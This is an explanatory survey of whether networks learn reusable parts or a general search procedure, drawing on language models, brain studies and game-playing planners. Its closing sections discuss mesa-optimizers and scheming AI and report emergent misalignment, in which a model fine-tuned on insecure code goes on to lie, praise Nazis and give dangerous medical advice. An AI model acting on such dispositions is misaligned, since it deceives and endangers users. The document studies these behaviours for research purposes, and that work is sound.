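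The counts are rough because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the scores of same-numbered experts across all layers, although expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next. If one favours Hebrew and the other English, averaging makes both look shared. The table therefore probably understates specialization, particularly since Hebrew and English routing differed most in the last layers.

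### The cost of adding languages

A model of fixed size often gets worse at its existing languages as developers add more, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. If languages shared all their circuitry, adding one would do almost no harm to the others. Languages with little training data can still gain from related ones, at least up to a point.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied this in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they compared a model trained on one language with a model trained on equal amounts of two:

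score = (2d − t)/d

Here d is the single-language model's 42 billion training tokens, and t is the total number of tokens the two-language model needs to reach the same loss, half of them in the other language. The score is 0 if t is 84 billion, meaning the other language neither helped nor hurt, and 0.5 if t is 63 billion.

Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. But languages more often slowed each other down, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

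The loss also rose with the number of languages, but by less in larger models, which suggests that limited capacity causes part of the increase. In the fitted formula, the part of the loss that depends on model size grows with the number of languages to the power of 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises that part by about 8%. The part that depends on data falls by about 3%, because what the model learns from one language helps with others. A model therefore has to grow to support more languages, but much more slowly than the number of languages.

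Training on many languages can harm performance much more in small models. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied a compact model that converts informal spellings into standard ones. Most languages did best when the model trained on only one to four languages, and a comparison that held the amount of data fixed indicated that more data did not make up for the harm. The two languages least related to the others benefited from training with more languages. The study used only one model size, so the best number of languages may be higher in a larger model.

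Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, asked how many dimensions an embedding space needs in principle to represent many languages. They required the space to keep the same similarities between concepts in every language, place translations closer together than different concepts, and distinguish any two words. They represented each word by a vector for its concept, joined to a short vector that identifies the language, and proved that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

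A small number of dimensions is enough because each added dimension multiplies the number of possible language vectors. Thirteen yes-or-no labels can distinguish 8,192 languages, although the additional conditions on similarity require more dimensions. The proof assumes that all languages use the same concepts with the same relations between them, whereas a real network has to learn this kind of sharing. It also doesn't account for converting each language's words into concepts and back.

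### How the number of parts grows with the number of languages

Most of the growth probably comes from that conversion work. Each new language has its own spellings and word forms, so the parts of the network that process input text and produce output text should grow roughly in proportion to the number of languages, while the middle should grow much less. For translation, the number of parts would then grow roughly as the square root of the number of language pairs, as in the neural race experiments of Saxe and colleagues.

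Whether two languages share a part in the middle of the network depends on whether both need the operation it performs and on how similar their grammars are. A new language can therefore add parts there too. Boguraev and colleagues point out that English marks only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for exactly two things. A direction trained on English number agreement might not handle the dual. The shared part would then need an extension for Arabic, which another language with a dual might also be able to use.

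Growth in the circuitry for reading and writing individual languages, like growth in stored facts, only weakly supports the argument that diversity favours learned optimizers. Grammatical operations are more relevant, but no one has measured how many distinct ones a model learns as its training covers more languages.

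## General and specialized systems in the human brain

The human brain also performs many tasks with one set of cells, and the debate over whether its parts are general or specialized is much older than today's neural networks. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules. He used the word strictly, for systems that work quickly and automatically on one kind of input and have little access to the person's other knowledge. For example, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought reasoning works differently, because anything a person knows can be relevant to a conclusion.

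In 2010, Michael Anderson proposed neural reuse as a rival to Fodor's theory. It holds that evolution and learning repeatedly put existing circuits to new uses. As a result, most brain regions take part in many kinds of task, and tasks differ mainly in which regions they combine. The theory therefore predicts reused circuits almost everywhere, rather than the specialized systems for perception and language that Fodor's theory predicts.

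### Specialized areas and the multiple-demand network

Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These studies have found areas that respond mainly to faces, to language, or to thinking about other people's thoughts. Other areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes, are active during many kinds of difficult task. Duncan (2010), in *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain*, called these areas the multiple-demand system and suggested that they help people reach a goal by assembling a series of sub-tasks.

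Most early evidence for this system came from averaging many people's scans, which can create a false overlap. If one person's arithmetic area lies where another person's memory area lies, the average shows a region active in both tasks, even though neither person has one. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, therefore looked for overlap within each person. They used seven tasks, each with a hard and an easy version. They used one task to locate the demanding-task regions in each brain, then measured those regions during the other six, which included arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response.

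Most of the regions were more active in the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. Language areas responded weakly or not at all to the same tasks, although they often lie beside the multiple-demand areas. The same researchers had reported in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012) that Broca's area, a well-known speech area, contains both kinds of tissue. Using data from 449 people, Assem, Glasser and colleagues located a core of ten multiple-demand areas in each hemisphere (*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, 2020).

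The brain therefore seems to have both specialized and widely reused parts, but as in language models, this conclusion depends on the unit studied. A voxel contains many neurons, so two tasks can activate the same voxel through different cells. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* raises the possibility that a region looks general because it contains several specialized groups of neurons. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that multiple-demand regions encode rules for sounds differently from rules for images.

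### Evidence from brain damage

Imaging shows that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Brain damage is a natural form of ablation. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients, each with damage in one part of the brain. For each patient, they estimated how much of the damage fell in the multiple-demand and language systems, and how far the patient's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had declined.

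| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Language system | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that patients with more damage tended to perform worse. The pattern is a weak double dissociation, since a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The researchers removed the part of the fluency score that fluid intelligence could predict, which makes an effect of multiple-demand damage on fluency harder to find. They also excluded patients with obvious language disorders, so the study provides little evidence about severe damage to the language system.

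A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), reached a different conclusion after comparing 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a test of visual puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if the damage was on the right. Whether patients had damage to multiple-demand regions, and how much, made no difference.

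The two studies measured the extent of damage differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage in the system, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each patient's damage that fell in it. On the second measure, a 2 cubic centimetre lesion entirely inside the system scores 100%, while a 40 cubic centimetre lesion half inside it scores only 50%, despite destroying ten times as much of the system. Comparing patients with and without multiple-demand damage was also difficult, because only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had none.

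Both studies found that fluid intelligence depends on some areas much more than others, but they disagree about whether those areas are the multiple-demand system. The evidence for a separate language system is stronger. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* reviews lesion studies and reports that damage to the language network impairs language and spares other abilities. If the brain used a single general procedure for everything, damage would not have such selective effects. The multiple-demand system is better described as a part, or a group of parts, that the brain reuses for many difficult tasks.

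### Shared subspaces in the monkey brain

Recordings from single neurons can show reuse in more detail than scans can. Macaques seem to have something like the human multiple-demand system. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026) scanned people and two macaques as they solved mazes with eye movements. Several active regions corresponded across the two species, but the monkeys had one large active region on the side of the frontal lobe where people have several, and only one monkey showed the expected parietal activity.

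In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in two monkeys that had learned three tasks. In each task, the monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking towards one of four targets.

| Task | Property to judge | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
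| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

Task C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. To find out whether the brain combined them too, the researchers trained a classifier to read the colour category from prefrontal activity during C2. The same classifier could read the colour during C1, even though the two tasks required different eye movements. A classifier trained to read the direction of the response in S1 also worked in C1. C1 therefore shared a subspace (a set of directions in neural activity) for colour with C2 and one for response with S1.

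During C1, the colour signal appeared in its shared subspace about 63 milliseconds before the response signal appeared in its own. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later response signal for the targets used in C1, but not for those used in C2. The monkeys had to work out the current task from rewards. As they worked out that it was C1, the colour signal became stronger and the signal for shape, which was now irrelevant, became weaker.

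This arrangement resembles the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found in recurrent networks, where an instruction selects among common steps. It also supports Anderson's theory at a finer level than brain regions. But colour signals carried over less well between tasks in the visual and parietal areas, and not significantly in the striatum, a deeper structure. The researchers designed the tasks to have steps in common. They also recorded activity without disrupting it, so the experiment does not show that the monkeys needed the shared subspaces.

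### Why a general factor does not prove a general procedure

Psychologists have a separate argument for a general mental ability. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and statistical analysis can summarize these correlations with a single general factor, called g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores. The most common interpretation is that g measures something real that causes good performance on all the tests.

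Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them and adds up their strengths. Each of the 60 abilities in the first test has a 60% chance of being in the second, so two tests share 36 on average. If all the abilities vary equally between people, the correlation is

r = shared abilities / abilities per test = 36/60 = 0.6

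A factor analysis of many such tests would find one general factor that accounts for about 60% of the variation, although Thomson's model contains no general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that the correlations between tests would disappear in this model if each test measured only one attribute. A mind made of reused parts, like Thomson's abilities, can therefore produce the same general factor as a mind with one general procedure.

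Language models show an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. The figure was 65.6% in an earlier analysis summarized in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In Thomson's model, one factor would explain 75% of the variation if each benchmark drew on 75 of 100 abilities.

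Language models could have a general factor without sharing computation across tasks. Suppose each model had a separate module for every benchmark, and all the modules improved with more parameters and training data. Models with more of both would score higher on every benchmark, so the scores would correlate strongly. A low correlation is also hard to interpret. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations among six benchmarks, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. Coding and knowledge may depend on different parts of the model, or the models with both scores may have differed too little on one of the tests for a correlation to show.

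### Brain-like domains in language models

Looking inside language models is more informative than comparing their scores. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether tasks that use the same brain network in people also use the same neurons in a language model. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

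Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. The average Jaccard overlap between the selected neurons was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered to another. While a model worked on the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with those neurons' activations on the other version of the problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

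| Domain of the altered neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was significant in every domain except social reasoning, and it appeared in all six models. An automatic grouping of the tasks by shared neurons nearly reproduced the four domains.

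Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary, which might have produced the groups. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by the similarity of their text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the grouping based on neurons scored 0.78, and the one based on the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which handles the language tasks fairly well but fails at the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from the rest, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning.

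These controls make it unlikely that the wording of the prompts explains the whole result, but other explanations remain. The text comparison covered the prompts but not the answers, and many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that help produce any number could increase the overlap. GPT-2 is also a limited control because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, and attribution patching can detect little in a model that does not distinguish the two.

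The separation is also less complete than the ratios suggest. Two tasks from different domains had about 6% of their top neurons in common, compared with 0.1% for two random sets of the same size. Two tasks from the same domain had about 23% in common, so most of their top neurons still differed, although some of that difference may be noise. For the top 5% of neurons, the Jaccard overlaps were 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains. The most important neurons are the most specialized, and the larger set around them is shared much more widely.

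The size of the losses also depended on the type of ablation. In one Qwen model, setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy within a domain by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. The original method caused larger losses because it feeds the model misleading information that pushes it towards the wrong answer. The models may therefore have other ways to solve the tasks when these neurons are simply set to zero.

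### Mixed results from other localization studies

Other attempts to find brain-like modules in language models have been less successful. Neuroscientists often locate a brain network by comparing activity in two conditions, such as reading stories about false beliefs and reading stories about outdated photographs. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 16 models, including five that also process images. It compared the two kinds of stories to find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what others think), and compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units for mathematics.

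Switching off the top 1% of mathematics units harmed performance on theory-of-mind tests more than switching off the top 1% of theory-of-mind units did. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage than removing the most active ones.

The methods differ enough that this result does not directly contradict the one from Han and colleagues. Jamaa and colleagues selected units by how active they were, and a unit can be active without affecting the answer. They also looked at the outputs of whole transformer blocks instead of individual MLP neurons. Comparing hard and easy arithmetic may also not suit language models. Multiple-demand areas become more active as a task gets harder, but a standard transformer performs the same number of operations per token for hard and easy problems.

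Domains that look separate can also overlap. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did. This is some evidence of a special connection, but Thomson's objection applies here too. The researchers also found causal evidence using a larger set of stories than earlier studies, and they describe their overall support for shared machinery as suggestive.

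### How far the analogy holds

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Brains have a reason to specialize even if it does not help them solve tasks, because neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy and a brain saves energy when only a few of its neurons are active at a time. Training a language model does not penalize active neurons, so the researchers conclude that specialization does not require pressure to save energy. They propose that using separate neurons for different computations prevents interference, both while the model processes text and while it learns, but they did not test this explanation directly.

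Long connections in a brain use more space and energy than short ones, which favours placing cells that work together close to one another. A transformer has no such constraint, and a neuron's position within its layer has no meaning. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. So although the models resemble the brain in terms of which tasks share neurons, they have no equivalent of a brain area.

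The researchers compare the result to the separate evolution of echolocation in bats and whales. Language models are a less independent case, because they learn from text that people wrote. Arithmetic, computer code and stories about people's feelings tend to appear in different documents, so some of the separation could come from the data. Brains develop under inherited constraints that give nearly everyone the same layout, whereas language models start from random weights. This makes the agreement among the six models more striking, although they all trained on similar text.

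The comparison is weakest for formal reasoning. Han and colleagues matched this domain to the multiple-demand system because arithmetic, logic and code all engage that system in people. For code, *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020) found strong responses to two programming languages in the multiple-demand system and weak or no responses in the language system. Programming is too recent for a brain area to have evolved for it, so people seem to learn it largely with brain systems they already have.

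Neuroscientists call the multiple-demand system general because it also responds to tasks without mathematics or code, such as remembering locations. The formal-reasoning neurons in the language models have not been shown to do this. Altering them lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 3 points, so they look specialized for manipulating numbers and symbols. A better test would include tasks such as remembering a list or suppressing a habitual answer, and vary the difficulty within every domain.

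A language model could still have a counterpart to the multiple-demand system outside the MLP neurons that Han and colleagues examined. Much of the reuse that other researchers have found in language models is in attention heads. Attribution patching can also miss components that track which task the model is doing.

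## Reusable parts and a single general search procedure

A part that many tasks use, such as the brain's multiple-demand system, does not have to perform a search. In a language model, the early layers that assemble tokens into words serve almost every task, but they do not optimize anything because they do not evaluate options against an objective.

The copying heads, addition neurons and shared grammar circuits support the claim that networks reuse parts. The argument about learned optimizers depends on a further claim, that one of the reused parts is a search procedure the network applies to every task, and evidence for reuse does not establish this.

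### Three tests

A part of a network is a general search procedure if it

1. compares alternatives, so that its choice depends on how the other options would turn out;
2. takes the target as an input, so that a new target redirects it without retraining;
3. works on tasks unlike the ones that formed it.

A program can be an optimizer without being general. A car's route planner can compare routes to any destination, but it cannot plan other things, such as meals. A chess program with a hand-written tree search compares moves only to find those most likely to win the game.

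None of the tests specifies an algorithm. *Searching for Search*, a forum post, points out that nobody has a clear definition of search and that the range of possible search algorithms is probably much wider than the usual examples. If researchers find no tree search in a network, the network might still be searching in some other way.

### The case for general search

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argues from four main premises that training is likely to produce a general procedure of this kind. He defines it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

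First, search does not have to be wasteful. People narrow down their options as they plan. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first finds a free hour, then picks a shop that will be nearby, and leaves the exact route for later. Choosing the hour rules out most plans before the person has considered any of them in full. Many of the people Wentworth had talked to instead pictured search as generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is far too slow for large problems.

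Search can also call itself. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a problem of the same kind. One procedure can solve both if it takes its start and end points as inputs. Because solving subproblems is useful, a procedure that accepts new targets has an advantage over one with a fixed target.

The third premise concerns heuristics. Efficient search needs them, and they tend to be specialized. Wentworth gives two reasons why a general procedure might not need a new set for every task. First, a general method can produce heuristics. In problem relaxation, the searcher ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. A standard path-finding method called A* adds this straight-line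 distance to the number of steps already taken and explores the branch with the lowest total next. A branch that has taken 6 steps and ends 3 squares from the exit has a total of 9, so A* explores it before a branch that has taken 4 steps and ends 8 squares away, which has a total of 12. Second, heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, "find a free hour first" helps with planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

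The last premise, that training favours compact solutions, is the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues. It supports both a library of reusable parts and a search procedure, so only the premises about subproblems and heuristics favour search over a library. But if good heuristics depend on the environment, a network trained in many environments has to learn new ones for each, unless it can produce them by relaxation. The number of separately learned parts could then keep growing even if the network has a single search procedure.

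Readers challenged several of the post's premises. Ivan Vendrov, who wrote the earlier post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, agreed that methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect search, and became substantially more inclined to expect it. Vendrov still rejected the premise about compactness, because weight decay favours small weights, not short descriptions. Vendrov argued that if training found compact solutions, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and simplicity may be roughly equivalent, since a network with fewer independent features sits in a broader region of low loss.

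Oliver Sourbut thought the definition was too broad. The formula for finding the best-fitting line through any set of data points takes in a problem and returns a solution in one step, without comparing alternatives. We therefore need a separate test for whether a network compares alternatives.

### The case for heuristics and narrow services

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so changing the goal redirects all of it. In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate. Its goals are hard to separate from its skills, and redirecting it would require changes to many of its parts. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able people who work on a factory farm. One loves animals and plans to give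 the wages to an animal charity, while the other enjoys the work. The first will probably do the job worse, however hard they try, because compassion affects how they handle the animals.

People are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which Carlsmith attributes to a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine". Yet habit and intuition drive much of what they do. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in cryptocurrency markets. Proponents of shard theory, which describes values as many separate influences that particular contexts activate, also emphasize this side of human behaviour. Because all real systems have limited resources and experience, Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain partly messy.

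Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a different case against a single general procedure. It argues that a large collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task, could together provide all the abilities of a general agent. The collection would then be general, but no single network in it would need a general search procedure.

A supporter of general search can reply that heuristics and narrow services fail on problems nobody prepared them for. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that agents in the real world often face such problems, which creates direct pressure towards generality if failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that the post should have included this point. A new problem that needs several services also requires something to divide it up and assign the pieces. Drexler answers that developing new services can itself be a service with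 a bounded task. Those who emphasize heuristics can add that most new problems recombine familiar steps, which reusable parts can handle.

Carlsmith also expects AI that matches people on diverse tasks to have a reasoning engine, so the remaining dispute is over how much of a system's behaviour depends on it. Nathan Helm-Burger, another reader of Wentworth's post, suggested testing whether an agent produces new heuristics for unfamiliar problems or keeps reusing the same few.

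### Planners in networks trained on one game

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the rules. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

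The researchers counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find the plans, they trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations at each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network appeared to abandon some when they turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move.

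To test whether the plans controlled the network's behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activations to represent "never" along the short route and a first step along the long one. They counted a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Route altered | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
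|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | From the trained classifiers | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From the trained classifiers | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random directions, but the classifiers' directions did better on average in every layer. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

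Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in another network with the same design. Its activations form a stack of grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. The planning works roughly as follows:

1. Certain channels store future moves, each in one direction. The network starts paths in them next to boxes and targets.
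2. A set of weights extends each path by one square at a time. These weights encode how a move changes a position, so they act as part of a learned model of the game.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

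When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also found path channels and path-extending weights in four networks they had trained independently.

The evidence from chess is less complete. Leela Chess Zero combines a network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that the network on its own looks ahead in certain positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly with the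 position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, meaning general expectations about which moves are good, can override the look-ahead. Finding a search procedure in a network therefore does not show that the search determines what the network does. Programs of this kind also train their networks to predict the moves that the tree search prefers, so the chess network, unlike the Sokoban networks, was trained to imitate a search.

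The Sokoban planner passes the test of comparing alternatives, because it replaces a blocked or weaker path with another. It partly passes the test of taking the target as an input. Moving a target square changes the plan, but the kind of goal, a box on every target, is built into the weights. The chess network's goal of winning is completely fixed.

Neither network has been shown to work on unfamiliar tasks. Bush and colleagues found that their network still planned in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level, but only after multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. All of these levels are versions of Sokoban, and weights that encode the effect of a push on a grid would be of little use in most other tasks. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a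 simplified version of Pac-Man, but in a separate agent. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In these cases, search arose from training on a single game. That is compatible with the toy model of learned optimization if each level counts as an instance, since every level needs its own plan. It does not support the idea that search comes from training on a variety of tasks, because variety within one task was enough, provided that the task rewarded looking ahead. Recurrence may not be necessary either. Vendrov had expected the usefulness of subproblems to favour search only in recurrent networks, but Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network trained on Sokoban.

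It is still unclear whether a network trained on several such games would learn one planner or several. Researchers could train a single network on Sokoban, mazes and Pac-Man, then damage the weights that extend paths in Sokoban and see whether planning in the other two games gets worse.

### Reasoning in written text

Language models that reason step by step may already have a general search procedure, though no single circuit contains it. The model writes down a possible approach, reads it back as part of its input, checks it, and then continues or tries something else. At each step, it can use the relevant specialized parts, such as the neurons that add numbers.

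Protein design is a good example because specialized biology models also exist for it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes how a model designed a small protein to bind to the receptor IL-7Rα. The model first proposed a way for the two proteins to interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Users can also set constraints in ordinary language, such as the number of helices or which amino acid the binding should bury.

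In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs from GPT-6.2 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of five targets. In the original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, 19% of 95 designs bound. OpenAI notes that the rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as binding. On a computational test of designing proteins around specified structural features, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, as did 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

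This kind of reasoning comes closer to passing all three tests than the game-playing networks do. The code explores alternatives, the prompt supplies the target, and the same method of proposing, checking and revising works in mathematics and programming. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar protein design was to the model, because its training data may have included a lot of biology. The procedure also relied on specialized models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for the 322 designs and selected which ones to test. The GPT-6 model's own knowledge of proteins may also occupy parts of the network that few other tasks use.

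A model that follows a general procedure in text therefore still needs separately learned parts. For each new task, it can reuse its way of breaking down a problem and has to learn only the missing knowledge or operation. This may explain some of the transfer between mathematics, science and coding in reinforcement learning, where training in each domain rewards the same habits of reasoning.

Whether such a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on what we count as part of the model. A single pass through the network may only produce a plausible next step, while the network and its text together compare options against a goal. The written search matters only if the answer depends on it, which researchers can test by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they can read some of the search in the text, including the goal if the text states it. Carlsmith similarly argues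 that the goals of agents built from language models are easier to access than those of an agent shaped only by reward.

### Restricting tasks to avoid learned optimizers

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers keep each system's tasks narrow to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Drawing on Drexler's work, they thought a collection of individual services might remain competitive with a single general system.

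Developers have since trained specialists in mathematics, coding or tool use, as this plan proposes, but they then merge them into one model that handles the whole range of tasks. The specialists also aren't narrow in the sense the proposal requires. Each starts as a copy of a model already trained on an enormous variety of text, so any general search procedure that this variety favours could be present before the specialist training begins.

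In the Sokoban results, training on a single game did not prevent search. To prevent it, developers would have to limit how much planning a task rewards as well as how many subjects it covers, and many useful tasks reward planning. Narrow training could still make learned search less dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and those of a planner that can only push boxes around a grid do not.

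The proposal also depends on narrow systems remaining competitive. They are still partly competitive in protein design, where specialized models choose the candidates and RFdiffusion's original success rate was higher. But 凤凰网 points out that if a general model can do the work, a company can pay for one GPT-6 subscription instead of separate specialized tools. Jointly trained language models also match or beat specialists in several domains. A developer who followed the 2019 proposal strictly would have to train each service from scratch on its own narrow data, losing the general knowledge that makes today's specialists useful.

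## Whether goals and dispositions are shared across tasks

A network can share skills between tasks without sharing goals. The same addition neurons could help produce honest accounts in one task and false accounts in another. A network with separate modules for medicine, finance and code could also tend to mislead people in all three. A mesa-optimizer that is dangerous across many tasks needs an objective that operates in all of them. Evidence that tasks share copying heads, or even a planner, does not show that they share an objective.

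Researchers cannot directly observe a language model's goals, so most of the evidence concerns dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. Researchers can use fine-tuning to test whether tasks share dispositions. If training on one task changes a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, those tasks probably share something that influences behavior.

### Emergent misalignment

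In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

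The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither dataset produced the effect, which suggests that the intent implied by the answers matters more than the code itself. However, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of samples after training on the educational version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the original insecure code.

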